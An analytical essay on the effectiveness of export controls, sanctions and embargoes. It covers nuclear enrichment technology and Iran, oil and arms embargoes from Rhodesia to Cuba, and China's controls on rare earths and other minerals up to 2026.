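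Estimates of the cost of an enrichment plant vary widely. Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan 2025), puts a plant able to supply one bomb a year at as little as $20 million. Acton thinks that developing the technology on a meaningful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars. The figures probably measure different things, since Kemp's is for a small plant and Acton's includes the cost of learning how to build one. A state starting from nothing has to pay for that learning, so Acton's figure seems the better guide to the cost of a first programme.

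Kemp's count also includes rich industrial countries such as Sweden and Italy, whose success is weak evidence about Libya's chances. The states that worried suppliers most relied on foreign technology. Acton notes that Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all use centrifuges based on technology taken from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, and that Brazil and India may too. Kemp could reply that these states had other options and bought designs because it was quicker. That is plausible, but it also means that they valued the time they saved.

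### Delay and deterrence

Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. He accepts that they force a state to develop its own machines and spend time fixing the faults, limit its access to better centrifuges, and can worsen internal weaknesses like Libya's. Acton goes further, saying that tighter controls since 1991 have "almost certainly helped to slow" the secret programmes discovered later, though he doesn't estimate by how many years. The two mostly agree, then, that controls delay a determined state without stopping it. A delay of several years can matter a great deal if something else changes in the meantime, as it did in South Africa and Libya.

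The political scientist Nicholas Miller studied the American threat to cut off aid, arms and trade, of which restrictions on nuclear goods are only a part. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made this threat credible. Since then, according to *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have failed to stop those already under way.

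The two findings are consistent. A government that depends on the United States and believes the threat of sanctions does not start a programme, so Washington has no reason to impose them. The governments that do start are mostly those that can manage without American help, and sanctions on them predictably fail. Counting only the sanctions that Washington imposed therefore underestimates how well sanctions work.

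An exception is a dependent state that misjudged the threat. In *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller (2014) uses Taiwan and Pakistan to argue that a credible threat can then halt even a running programme. Taiwan relied on the United States for its defence and gave up its programme under American pressure. Washington did not keep up the pressure on Pakistan. It cut off aid in April 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States soon cared more about getting Pakistan's help than about punishing it.

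Miller also finds that states dependent on the United States have been less likely to seek nuclear weapons since the late 1970s, and he credits the threat of sanctions with much of the worldwide decline in new programmes. American protection, which gives many of these states less need for a bomb, is a poor explanation for the later decline because most of them had it before the laws changed.

This pressure relies on the asymmetric dependence Hirschman described. A state that could easily build its own centrifuges may still be unable to replace its main ally or its largest export market. The pressure weakens if American power or reliability declines. Miller (2019) proposed steps to keep sanctions usable against proliferation. Bell and Tretter (2023) expect the United States to have more trouble making and upholding nonproliferation deals and to have to "pay more" for them.

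### The complaint under Article IV

Article IV of the NPT promises members "the fullest possible exchange" of nuclear materials, equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, in return for giving up nuclear weapons. Most members read the treaty as allowing anything short of making a weapon, including enrichment, but American officials read it more narrowly. The suppliers practise what they call restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, so a state can obey every rule and still find nobody willing to sell it such a plant.

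States outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group complain that it deprives them of nuclear technology and imposes requirements they had no part in writing, much as Greece complained of the arms convention in 1925. The group acknowledges the complaint but answers that its members have refused exports to few NPT parties, and that most members are large importers and must give the same assurances themselves.

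The requirement that members give the same assurances is a better answer than the low number of refusals, which proves little because buyers who expect a refusal do not apply. The requirement is a real difference from 1925, when producing states could arm from their own factories without telling anyone.

India is the hardest case for the Nuclear Suppliers Group to explain. In 2008 its members let India buy nuclear goods for civilian plants under inspection, although India had never joined the NPT and kept its weapons. In return, India offered, among other things, to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and to continue its halt to nuclear testing. NPT members without nuclear weapons, such as Brazil and South Africa, have to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. An importing state could fairly conclude that it would have got better terms by building a bomb first.

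### Iran after the attacks of 2025 and 2026

The 2015 agreement came closest to holding Iran to a limit. It capped the number of Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, and it limited enrichment to 3.67%. Iran also needed approval to import certain dual-use goods and had to let inspectors monitor its production of centrifuge parts. In return, it got relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

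On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 June and the United States joined on 22 June, according to the agency's latest report, published by the Iranian outlet Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran agreed to new inspection procedures in Cairo in September but cancelled them in November.

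The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared that plant in 2025 but has never let inspectors in. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds any nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

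A second war began on 28 February 2026, bringing further attacks on nuclear sites and leading to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Heavy fighting wound down in April. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, and inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

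Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% a bomb would use, and inspectors visited its sites almost daily. By 13 November 2026, they could not verify that stock or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the highly enriched material was still near Isfahan (The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). The agency can't rule out that Iran has diverted some of the uranium, but that isn't evidence that it has.

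The bombing badly damaged Iran's large enrichment plants, as it had Germany's synthetic fuel works in 1944, but centrifuges are easier to hide than hydrogenation plants. Iran still has its engineers, decades of experience and probably much of its uranium, so foreign suppliers have little left to withhold that would determine whether it can rebuild. Iran lost most of its known capacity to enrich uranium in the attacks, which also led to the loss of the inspections that had shown other countries what it was doing.

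Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while it is under threat of attack. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore the agency's access (Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026)). A week earlier, President Trump had suggested that the United States did not need a deal with Iran to end the war.

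## Embargoes on oil and weapons parts, 1965 to 2026

A nuclear weapons programme can stop buying abroad once it has its plant and trained staff, but an army needs fuel every day and spare parts every month. The target of an embargo on these goods therefore has to keep finding new supplies, though oil and ordinary electronic parts have far more sellers than centrifuges do. In most embargoes since 1965, it has mattered a great deal whether a neighbouring country would pass the goods on.

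| Target | What it lacked | Supply before and during the embargo | Main way in | Did the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodesia, 1965–79 | all oil | needed 200,000 gallons a day under rationing, got 220,000 in 1966 | South Africa and Mozambique | no |
| South Africa, oil, from 1973 | nearly all oil | tankers kept coming, at higher prices | secret deals with traders and oil companies | no |
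| South Africa, arms, from 1977 | aircraft, engines, electronics | old suppliers left, others replaced them | Israel, foreign licences and parts | for some weapons |
| Iraq, 1990–2003 | nearly all major weapons | oil exports fell from nearly 3 million barrels a day to almost none, then recovered under UN supervision | Jordan, Syria, Turkey | mostly |
| North Korea, refined oil, from 2017 | all oil | 4.5 million barrels a year before, a cap of 0.5 million after | transfers at sea, then Russian ports | no |
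| Russia, from 2022 | all but older chips | imports of listed military goods down about a tenth by 2023 | China, Hong Kong, Turkey and others | no |
| Cuba, from January 2026 | most of its oil | no oil imports in January | one large Russian tanker by May | supply cut, political aim open |

### Rhodesia and the Beira patrol

In November 1965 the white minority government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, declared independence from Britain to avoid majority rule. The country was landlocked and had no oil. Its crude came by pipeline from Beira, a port in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique, to a single refinery at Umtali. Britain imposed oil sanctions in December, and the refinery received no crude after the end of the year, according to the foreign secretary David Owen (Hansard, 1978). Prime Minister Harold Wilson said in January 1966 that sanctions might end the rebellion "within a matter of weeks rather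 than months". His intelligence advisers had already warned that even a full trade embargo would not cripple Rhodesia.

Petrol and diesel could still reach Rhodesia by road from South Africa, or by rail through Lourenço Marques, Mozambique's other large port. In *The Beira Patrol*, Mobley (2002) used declassified British papers to show how the British government came to guard the wrong route. In February 1966, British newspapers reported that lorries were carrying fuel from South Africa, but public attention soon turned to two tankers that seemed to be heading for Beira. Britain sent warships in March. On 5 April, one of the warships had to escort the Greek tanker Joanna V into port because Greece had refused permission to turn it back.

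Four days later the Security Council passed Resolution 221, which let Britain use force against ships taking Rhodesian oil to Beira. Britain had drafted the text to cover only that port and only its own navy, since a broader resolution might have led to sanctions on South Africa. The patrol kept oil out of the pipeline, but by September 1966 the British government estimated that 220,000 gallons a day were reaching Rhodesia by other routes. The country needed only 200,000 under strict rationing, so the embargo never cut supply below that level.

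In its first five years the patrol intercepted 47 tankers and let 42 of them proceed. Portugal counted 169 tankers entering Lourenço Marques in the thirteen months to May 1967, 58 of them under the British flag. British companies also helped supply Rhodesia. Owen later wrote in Insider Zim that the French company Total supplied the country while Shell and BP compensated Total with oil in South Africa. The companies told the British government about the swap in 1968, and it took no steps at the time to consider prosecution. The swap ended in 1971, and the companies apparently went back to supplying Rhodesia directly without telling ministers. Owen argued that their withdrawal would have changed little, because Esso had offered in 1970 to supply the whole Rhodesian market at a steep discount.

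The Royal Navy estimated that closing both Mozambican ports would tie up about fifteen frigates, and oil could still have come through South Africa. It estimated that closing every port in both Mozambique and South Africa would take seven aircraft carriers and thirty escorts on station. So the small patrol stayed until Mozambique became independent in June 1975. The patrol had used 76 ships, at an estimated cost of £100 million.

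Rhodesia's wider trade followed the same pattern. The Spectator's *A mug's game* (1968) reviewed the UN's first report on mandatory sanctions, which covered the first half of 1967. The countries that reported had cut their purchases from Rhodesia to $25 million, less than a quarter of the 1965 rate, and their sales to $30 million, about a third. But the figures left out South Africa, Zambia, Malawi and Mozambique, which had taken nearly half of Rhodesia's exports before independence.

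The sanctions made fuel more expensive for Rhodesia, which was still rationing petrol in mid-1967, a minister said in Hansard (1967). Another minister acknowledged in Hansard in 1978 that a real cut-off would have gravely impaired Rhodesia's ability to keep fighting its civil war. But South Africa controlled the fuel supply, and Rhodesia depended on it almost wholly after Mozambique closed its border in 1976. That year South Africa held back fuel and ammunition while American diplomats pressed for a settlement. In September, after a few months of this pressure, Rhodesia's leader, Ian Smith, accepted majority rule in principle, which ten years of British patrols had not achieved.

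### South Africa's own embargoes

In 1963 the Security Council asked states to stop selling arms to South Africa. It made this binding in 1977 but never imposed a binding oil embargo. Arab producers stopped selling oil to South Africa in 1973. Iran then became its main supplier, but stopped after the 1979 revolution.

Oil still reached South Africa despite the embargo. Multinational Monitor (1981) reports that the Shipping Research Bureau, a Dutch group that traced tankers, counted 150 sailing there between January 1979 and March 1980, some without the knowledge of the exporting country's government. South Africa paid heavily for the secrecy. *How Chiavelli earned his tax free millions* (Koch, 1995) reports that one broker made $7.5 million a month from a deal in 1980. President P. W. Botha said in 1986 that the country had spent 22 billion rand more than normal on oil between 1973 and 1984,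 and *Liberia, flags of convenience and corporate capitalism* (Sharife) repeats his figure. Botha had reason to stress the cost to a domestic audience, but brokers' fees of that size make a large total believable.

South Africa also made petrol from coal, using the Fischer-Tropsch process that Germany had used in the Second World War. Newsbase dates the founding of the state company Sasol to 1950, although IISD's *Understanding the Role of Subsidies in South Africa's Coal-Based Liquid Fuel Sector* (2020) traces it to the embargo of the 1970s. The embargo better explains the two much larger plants that Sasol opened in the early 1980s. In 1978 coal supplied only about 4% of South Africa's oil consumption, and British officials expected that share to reach about a sixth within a few years. Owen concluded that, with stockpiles and saving, even a total embargo would take some years to have its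 full effect.

The protection was expensive to maintain. IISD notes that Sasol becomes unprofitable when oil is cheap, which has tended to bring more subsidies. South Africa's conventional refineries have also declined. Nesengani, writing for the South African Reserve Bank, finds that refining capacity has halved in the past decade and imported products now meet more than half of fuel demand. After war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the country spent an extra $3.5 billion on fossil fuel imports between March and August 2026, according to BusinessTech's *South Africa hit with extra R56 billion fuel bill shock* (2026).

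Scholars disagree about how far South Africa replaced imported weapons with its own. Birdi, Dunne and Saal (1999) write that the 1977 embargo led it to build a largely self-sufficient industry that could meet its demand for sophisticated weapons. Mangasarian, in *Independence or Dependence?*, says that South Africa failed to build, let alone develop, a single major weapon system during the Cold War. He applies a strict standard, asking how much of each weapon was foreign, and concedes that even Germany, Japan and Sweden put imported engines in their aircraft. For Birdi and colleagues, self-sufficiency is only the starting point for their study of how military spending affected South African industry.

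The two views are compatible because the embargo limited South Africa most in the weapons that were hardest to copy. The country made good artillery and armoured vehicles but could not make a modern fighter, and by 1988 Cuban and Angolan pilots in Soviet MiG-23s were outclassing its ageing Mirages over Angola. Supplies that got around the embargo partly made up for these limits. According to Mangasarian, Israel became South Africa's main supplier after 1977, and *Embargo Disimplemented* (Landgren, 1989) also lists France, West Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States as sources of military technology. Firms could often claim that equipment was for civilian use, according to evidence given to South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission and published by SABC.

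### Iraq: a wide mandate and inspectors

Iraq had plenty of oil and bought nearly all its major weapons abroad. When it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council banned almost all trade with it and then authorised navies to stop ships. The Council had earlier let Britain guard one port to enforce sanctions on Rhodesia, but the Iraq mandate covered every route and bound every state. Iraq's neighbours Turkey and Saudi Arabia closed the pipelines that carried most of its oil, and oil exports fell from nearly three million barrels a day to almost nothing.

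After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range over 150 km. It sent inspectors to check, and the embargo was to stay in place until they were satisfied. By 1998 the inspectors had supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and found a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied. They left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002.

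Iraq evaded the oil embargo more as time passed. From late 1996 it could sell oil through a UN account that paid for food, medicine and other approved goods, and it earned extra money by demanding secret payments from its customers. It also sold oil outside this arrangement to Jordan, Turkey and, from 2000, Syria. The United States and Britain tolerated the Jordanian and Turkish trade because both countries were allies that had also lost money from the embargo. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, estimated Iraq's illicit income since 1990 at about $11 billion.

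Some of the money bought weapons parts. Inspectors who returned in 2002 found that Iraq had illegally imported 380 rocket engines and that its Al Samoud 2 missile had flown up to 183 km in tests. They began destroying the missiles in March 2003. But the Iraq Survey Group found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. Iraq also had not replaced the tanks and aircraft it lost in 1991.

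Iraq is the clearest success in this group. Inspectors destroyed the weapons Iraq already had, while the embargo made it hard to buy more. Iraq broke the missile limit mostly in the years when no inspectors were in the country. Without inspectors, outsiders also could no longer tell that Iraq was keeping to the other limits. The United States and Britain invaded partly because they believed Iraq still had weapons it had already given up.

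Iraqi civilians bore much of the harm. Incomes collapsed and hospitals ran short of basic supplies. A survey UNICEF published in 1999 suggested that deaths among young children had more than doubled. Later surveys found no such rise, and demographers have since concluded that Iraq's government manipulated the data. The hardship was still real, and it steadily weakened support for the embargo in the Security Council.

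### North Korea's oil cap

North Korea has coal but no oil. In December 2017, after its sixth nuclear test and its first tests of intercontinental missiles, the Security Council capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. The American government estimated that it had been importing 4.5 million barrels of refined oil a year. But the Council allowed 4 million barrels of crude a year, which China supplied mainly by pipeline and which North Korea could refine itself. Even perfect enforcement would have cut its total oil imports only by about half, from about 8.5 million barrels a year to 4.5 million.

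Enforcement was imperfect. Tankers met North Korean ships in the East China Sea and pumped fuel across at night, often with their tracking transponders off. In 2018 the United States told the Council's sanctions committee that North Korea had already exceeded the cap. It asked the committee to halt further deliveries for the year, but China and Russia blocked the request.

A UN panel of experts continued to use satellite images and shipping records to document the smuggling, though it had no right to inspect North Korean ports. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. According to the White House, Russia shipped more than 165,000 barrels of refined oil to North Korea that month, a third of the annual limit. A group of eleven governments took over the monitoring and estimated that Russia delivered more than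 a million barrels in 2024.

The resolution capping North Korea's fuel imports is still in force, but one of the states that wrote it supplies the banned fuel. A Security Council mandate can bind reluctant neighbours, as it did Turkey and Saudi Arabia in 1990, but it depends on the continued support of the five permanent members. The cap did not slow the weapons programme much, because missiles and warheads use far less fuel than an army or a transport system. North Korea resumed testing intercontinental missiles in 2022.

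### Russia's missing chips

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Security Council could not mandate an embargo because Russia, as a permanent member, could veto it. Russia exports oil, gas and metals, but its factories make only older kinds of chip, so the United States, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and others restricted sales of chips and other parts to it. The United States also applied its rules to foreign chipmakers.

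Russian weapons depended on foreign parts. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems in 2022 and found at least 450 kinds of foreign component, most of them American. But many were ordinary chips that distributors sell by the million, which makes them much harder to track than an oil tanker.

Russian imports fell sharply in spring 2022 and then recovered. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia imported $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods", the parts that Ukraine's allies most want to keep from Russian weapons makers. That was only about 10% less than before the controls. Russia had stopped publishing detailed trade data, so these figures come from commercial customs records and may miss some shipments.

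Most of the goods now came through other countries. American officials said in 2024 that China supplied about 90% of Russia's microelectronics. Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found that European exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan jumped after the invasion, which suggested rerouting. This trade replaced only a small part of what Europe had sold Russia directly. Threats against middlemen had some effect. After the United States threatened foreign banks with sanctions in December 2023, Chinese banks began refusing Russian payments, and China's exports of the listed goods to Russia fell in the following months.

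Russia also paid more for controlled goods. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese export prices for these goods rose 87% between 2021 and 2024 when Russia was the buyer and 9% for other buyers. China's sales of ball bearings to Russia rose 76% in value but fell 13% in quantity, so the average price about doubled. An embargo that fails to stop a good can still raise its price like a heavy tax, and when it does, the value of trade overstates how much the target is getting.

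Russian weapons output rose despite the chip controls. The research groups RUSI and the Open Source Centre estimated that Russia made 420 Kh-101 cruise missiles in 2023, up from 56 in 2021. It might have made more without the controls, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how many. But a missile uses too few chips for higher prices to matter much to a government determined to buy them. The controls failed if their aim was to hold Russian missile production at or below its pre-war level.

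### Two blockades at Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran closed the strait to what it called hostile shipping. The United States responded with a naval blockade of Iran. *Dual Hormuz Blockade Cuts Ship Transits to Near Zero* (Prem and Lee, 2026) reports that by late April the closure and the blockade had together cut traffic to a few ships a day, most of them linked to Iran, and oil cost more than $100 a barrel.

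In June Iran lifted its blockade of the Strait of Hormuz under a ceasefire deal, then announced a new closure about a week later, blaming Israeli strikes in Lebanon. JNS's *Shipping through Strait of Hormuz slows after Iran announces renewed closure* cites a count showing that crossings fell from 26 on Saturday to five on Sunday. Iran now demands that ships obtain a permit from a new agency. It also wants compensation, an end to sanctions and the American blockade, and a permanent end to the war, according to IBTimes AU's *Strait of Hormuz Update* (2026).

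Nobody knows exactly how much traffic gets through the Strait of Hormuz. IBTimes AU's *Strait of Hormuz Latest* (2026) compares several counts from November. The IMF's tracker recorded two crossings on one day against a normal 85, while a British naval agency put overall traffic about 65% below its pre-war level. Much of the difference between the counts comes from ships under American escort that switch off their transponders. The most useful figure comes from a naval advisory reported in Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026). American forces assisted about 32 crossings a day between 22 and 25 November, against an average of 138 vessels a day in 2025. Attackers had struck 17 tankers since the start of the month. Iran says some tankers hit mines, but no maritime authority has confirmed this.

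Most of the ships that Iran stops belong to countries that are not fighting it, so its closure of the Strait of Hormuz has hurt importers of Gulf oil more directly than it has hurt the United States. To calm the oil market, Washington weakened its sanctions on Russia by temporarily letting buyers take Russian oil that the sanctions had left stranded at sea. The closure may do longer-lasting damage to the legal right of passage through straits. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which protects that right, and Atlantic Council's *The crisis in the Strait of Hormuz is a heavy blow* (2026) reports fears in the shipping industry that other coastal states will start to charge tolls or limit passage. Brent crude was at about $93 in late November, and Iran and the United States had not agreed on terms for reopening the strait.

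### Cuba without tankers

Cuba relied on oil from Venezuela and Mexico. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which ended Venezuelan supplies. President Trump also threatened tariffs on any country that sent Cuba oil. Mexico suspended its shipments, although its president objected to the harm to Cuban hospitals and schools. That month was the first since 2015 in which Cuba imported no oil, according to UNN's *Cuba for the first time in ten years is completely without oil* (2026).

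The American government avoided the word "blockade", but Nicas and Triebert's *Un nuevo bloqueo de EU está sofocando a Cuba* used ship-tracking data to argue that the policy worked as one. In February the US Coast Guard intercepted a tanker of Colombian fuel oil within 112 km of Cuba. In March the Treasury also barred Cuba from receiving Russian oil, according to UNN's *US banned Cuba from receiving Russian oil despite energy crisis* (2026). One large Russian tanker still got through and brought brief relief in April.

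By mid-May Cuba had no diesel or fuel oil left, its energy minister said, and parts of Havana were without power for 20 to 22 hours a day. The grid ran on domestic crude, natural gas and renewables, according to Infostart's *Kuba az amerikai olajblokád fő károsultja, teljesen kifogyott dízelből és fűtőolajból* (2026). These sources kept some electricity flowing, but very little. Cuba had installed 1,300 megawatts of solar power in two years, but without fuel the grid was too unstable to make good use of it.

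Britain could not close Rhodesia's land borders and would not confront South Africa. Cuba, by contrast, is an island, and the United States was willing to threaten Cuba's suppliers. Mexico was especially vulnerable to such threats because it depends heavily on trade with the United States. The United States acted without a Security Council mandate, and UN human rights experts called the fuel blockade unlawful.

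The fuel that still gets into Cuba seems to come in small loads. By early October American authorities had intercepted 90 shipments of biodiesel bound for the island, according to CBS News' *U.S. intercepts $3 million worth of fuel shipments to Cuba* (2026). The shipments were worth $3 million in all, or about $33,000 each, far less than a tanker's cargo. DeCamp (2026), in *US Coast Guard Says It Intercepted Ship Carrying Fuel To Cuba*, reports that one ship the Coast Guard boarded in September was a container vessel.

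The United States wants to remove Cuba's president, Miguel Díaz-Canel, which is much harder than cutting off oil. On 5 November, ten months into the cut-off, it announced more sanctions on Cuba's oil shipping, which suggests that the shortage had not yet produced the political change it wanted. The Rio Times' *US Sanctions Cuban Oil Shippers, Two Ships* (2026) reports sanctions on two ships and six companies, while Schuler's *U.S. Targets Cuba's Oil Tanker Fleet in New Sanctions Crackdown* (2026) reports that five Cuban-flagged vessels were named as blocked property and that foreign companies are now at risk too.

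## China's controls on rare earths and other minerals, 2010 to 2026

China was a target of the Western embargo in the 1950s. Since 2010 it has imposed its own supply controls, mostly on metals that the world uses in small amounts but can't easily get elsewhere. Its main targets have been Japan and the United States, rich industrial states of the kind that replaced imported petrol or rubber in the Second World War. Both have good chemists and plenty of capital, and the United States also has ore. They were short of plants that turn ore into usable metal, because that business had moved to China while Chinese supplies were cheap and reliable.

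### Why refining is the chokepoint

Rare earths are seventeen chemically similar metals. Four of them (neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium) go into the strong permanent magnets inside electric cars, wind turbines, industrial motors and many weapons. Magnets account for about 95% of rare earth consumption by value, according to a 2026 study of rare earth supply by the International Energy Agency (IEA).

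The metals are fairly common in the earth's crust, though seldom concentrated enough to be worth mining. Separating them is harder. Refiners dissolve the concentrated ore and mix the solution with a solvent that takes up some of the elements slightly more readily than others, then repeat the step many times until each element is nearly pure. Other plants turn the resulting oxides into metal and alloy powder, which magnet makers press and heat.

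In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% and made 94% of the finished magnets. China's share alone adds 3,600 points to the Herfindahl index of market concentration for mining and nearly 8,300 for refining. The IEA lists Myanmar, Australia and the United States as the next largest miners, so an importer could find some ore without China but would have trouble getting it refined anywhere else.

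Western firms developed the separation methods decades ago, and the United States led the world in rare earths in the 1980s. Its main mine, Mountain Pass in California, stopped producing in 2002 because Chinese producers had lower costs, looser environmental rules and state investment. Rebuilding is expensive: the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* finds that refineries for critical minerals cost 20% to over 150% more to build outside the leading country, and about 50% more to run. Only one company outside China sells the equipment for a process that helps magnets withstand heat, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

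Controlling ore also gives a state some leverage. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt but refines little of it, restricted cobalt exports in 2025. Cobalt prices rose by about 130% between January 2025 and April 2026, largely because of those restrictions, according to the IEA.

### The 2010 halt in shipments to Japan

On 7 September 2010 the Japanese coast guard arrested a Chinese fishing captain near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Chinese customs officials then stopped shipments of rare earths to Japan, according to the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute. Japan released the captain without charge a few days after the press reported the halt.

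China always denied imposing a ban, and some scholars accept the denial. Japan's trade ministry surveyed 152 firms that October, and all 31 respondents that traded in rare earths reported some difficulty (Vekasi 2018, *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*). Of these, 45% said that Chinese customs had held their goods at the port, and 35% said that it had refused them a licence. But the political scientist Iain Johnston found no obvious pattern in Japan's import records. The survey is probably the better evidence, because Japan imported so little by weight that one smuggled cargo could hide a gap in the monthly totals.

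Two months earlier, China had also cut its export quotas for the rest of the year by 72%, which affected every buyer. Prices soared, with cerium, used in catalysts and for polishing glass, rising from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to $150.55 in July 2011, according to *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think*, an article from Human Progress, a group that favours free markets. The price peaked about ten months after Japan released the captain, so the quotas and speculation probably explain more of the rise than the halt does.

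Gholz and Hughes (2021) chose this episode for *Market structure and economic sanctions* because it looked like the best possible case for a sanction, with a near-monopoly seller and a dependent buyer. They traced how Japanese firms responded and concluded that Japan avoided most of the harm. Stocks covered the gap in supply. One supplier, Santoku, held a year's worth of recyclable waste from magnet grinding, and its customers asked it to build this up to two years' worth instead of using it.

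The slower adjustments came from several directions:

- Small Chinese miners smuggled their output through neighbouring countries, and the Chinese government could not police them all.
- Japan's state metals agency put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian company with a rich mine at Mount Weld, and Mountain Pass reopened.
- Refineries switched catalysts for a time, and magnet makers learned to use less dysprosium. Japan's total demand for rare earths is now 30% lower than in 2010, though some of that fall would have happened anyway as LEDs replaced fluorescent lamps.

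Gholz and Hughes make a good case that the halt did Japan little damage, but by their account China ended it when Japan returned the captain. The halt was too short to show what a year without Chinese supplies would have done. Some of the adjustment was also reversed when prices fell. The American company that had reopened Mountain Pass went bankrupt in 2015, and Lynas survived only because its Japanese backers supported it.

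Meanwhile, China's hold on the later stages of production grew stronger. Its share of magnet production was only about 50% in 2005. Japan's effort to avoid Chinese rare earths seems to have driven some of its magnet makers to countries where they could use Chinese inputs freely, according to Rhodium Group's *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining*. Japan became less exposed to a halt in raw rare earths, but the world became more vulnerable to losing its supply of magnets.

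Vekasi compared Japan with the United States, which faced the same quotas and prices without the political threat. On her scale of import diversity, where 0 means a single supplier and 1 means many, both countries were at about 0.2 before 2010. A few years later Japan was at about 0.6 and the United States at about 0.4, so high prices alone had not led American buyers to diversify as much. China gained little from the episode beyond the captain's release, since Japan kept the islands and in 2012 bought some of them from their private owner.

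### Gallium and germanium

China's next controls covered gallium, a metal used in fast chips and LEDs, and germanium, which is used in infrared lenses, optical fibre and solar cells. China makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium (gallium from ore rather than scrap) and about 60% of its germanium. From August 2023 it required a licence to export either metal. On 3 December 2024, in retaliation for wider American chip controls, it banned sales of both to the United States, together with antimony. The US Geological Survey had estimated the month before that a total ban on gallium and germanium could cost the American economy $3.4 billion.

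The controls affected American industry much less than China's market share would suggest. *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, a study by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, compared American imports, consumption and prices before and after the controls. Imports of gallium arsenide wafers, the discs on which firms build certain chips, fell from 424,000 kg in 2022 to 110,000 kg in 2025. But imports of gallium metal more than tripled in 2025, American firms made more of their own wafers, and reported gallium consumption held steady.

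The ban could stop little direct trade, because China's share of American gallium metal imports had already dropped from over half in the late 2010s to 18% in 2021–24. Canada, Japan and Germany had become the main suppliers. Much of their metal probably came from China, which makes almost all primary gallium. Refiners in these countries could still buy from China and sell to the United States, much as South Africa had passed oil on to Rhodesia.

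The evidence on germanium is weaker because the United States doesn't publish its consumption. Imports of germanium metal averaged 13,500 kg a year in 2021 and 2022, rose to more than 20,000 kg in each of the next two years, then fell by about two-thirds in 2025. Takshashila suggests that firms had stocked up and were using those stocks, and notes that the United States recycles germanium from old military lenses. The stockpiling explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from trade figures.

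Prices rose steeply, and the IEA found in 2026 that gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. Takshashila concludes that the controls raised American costs but gave China no lasting leverage. That seems right for the United States as a whole, but national totals would not show a shortage at a few defence firms, which have the fewest substitutes for gallium chips.

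### The licences of 2025

On 4 April 2025, days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven heavier rare earths, their compounds and the magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply in April and May. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere ran some plants below capacity and shut others temporarily because they couldn't get magnets. Hyundai and Kia, which hold about a year's stock according to *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026), were less exposed.

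The United States and China agreed to a 90-day truce, and Chinese officials granted more licences, but not evenly across countries. *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that China sent the United States 17 tons of yttrium between April and December 2025, compared with 333 tons in the eight months before the controls. Some engine makers, which use yttrium in coatings that keep parts from melting, began to ration it. Buyers may have stocked up before April, which would exaggerate the fall, but hardly enough to explain a 95% drop. In November 2025, Chinese magnet shipments to Europe were 60% higher than a year earlier, while those to the United States were 11% lower.

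A ban like the one on gallium gives every buyer the same reason to find another supplier, whereas licences allow officials to supply one country and delay supplies to another. Camba (2025), in *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis*, argues that this flexibility lets Beijing influence how foreign firms adapt.

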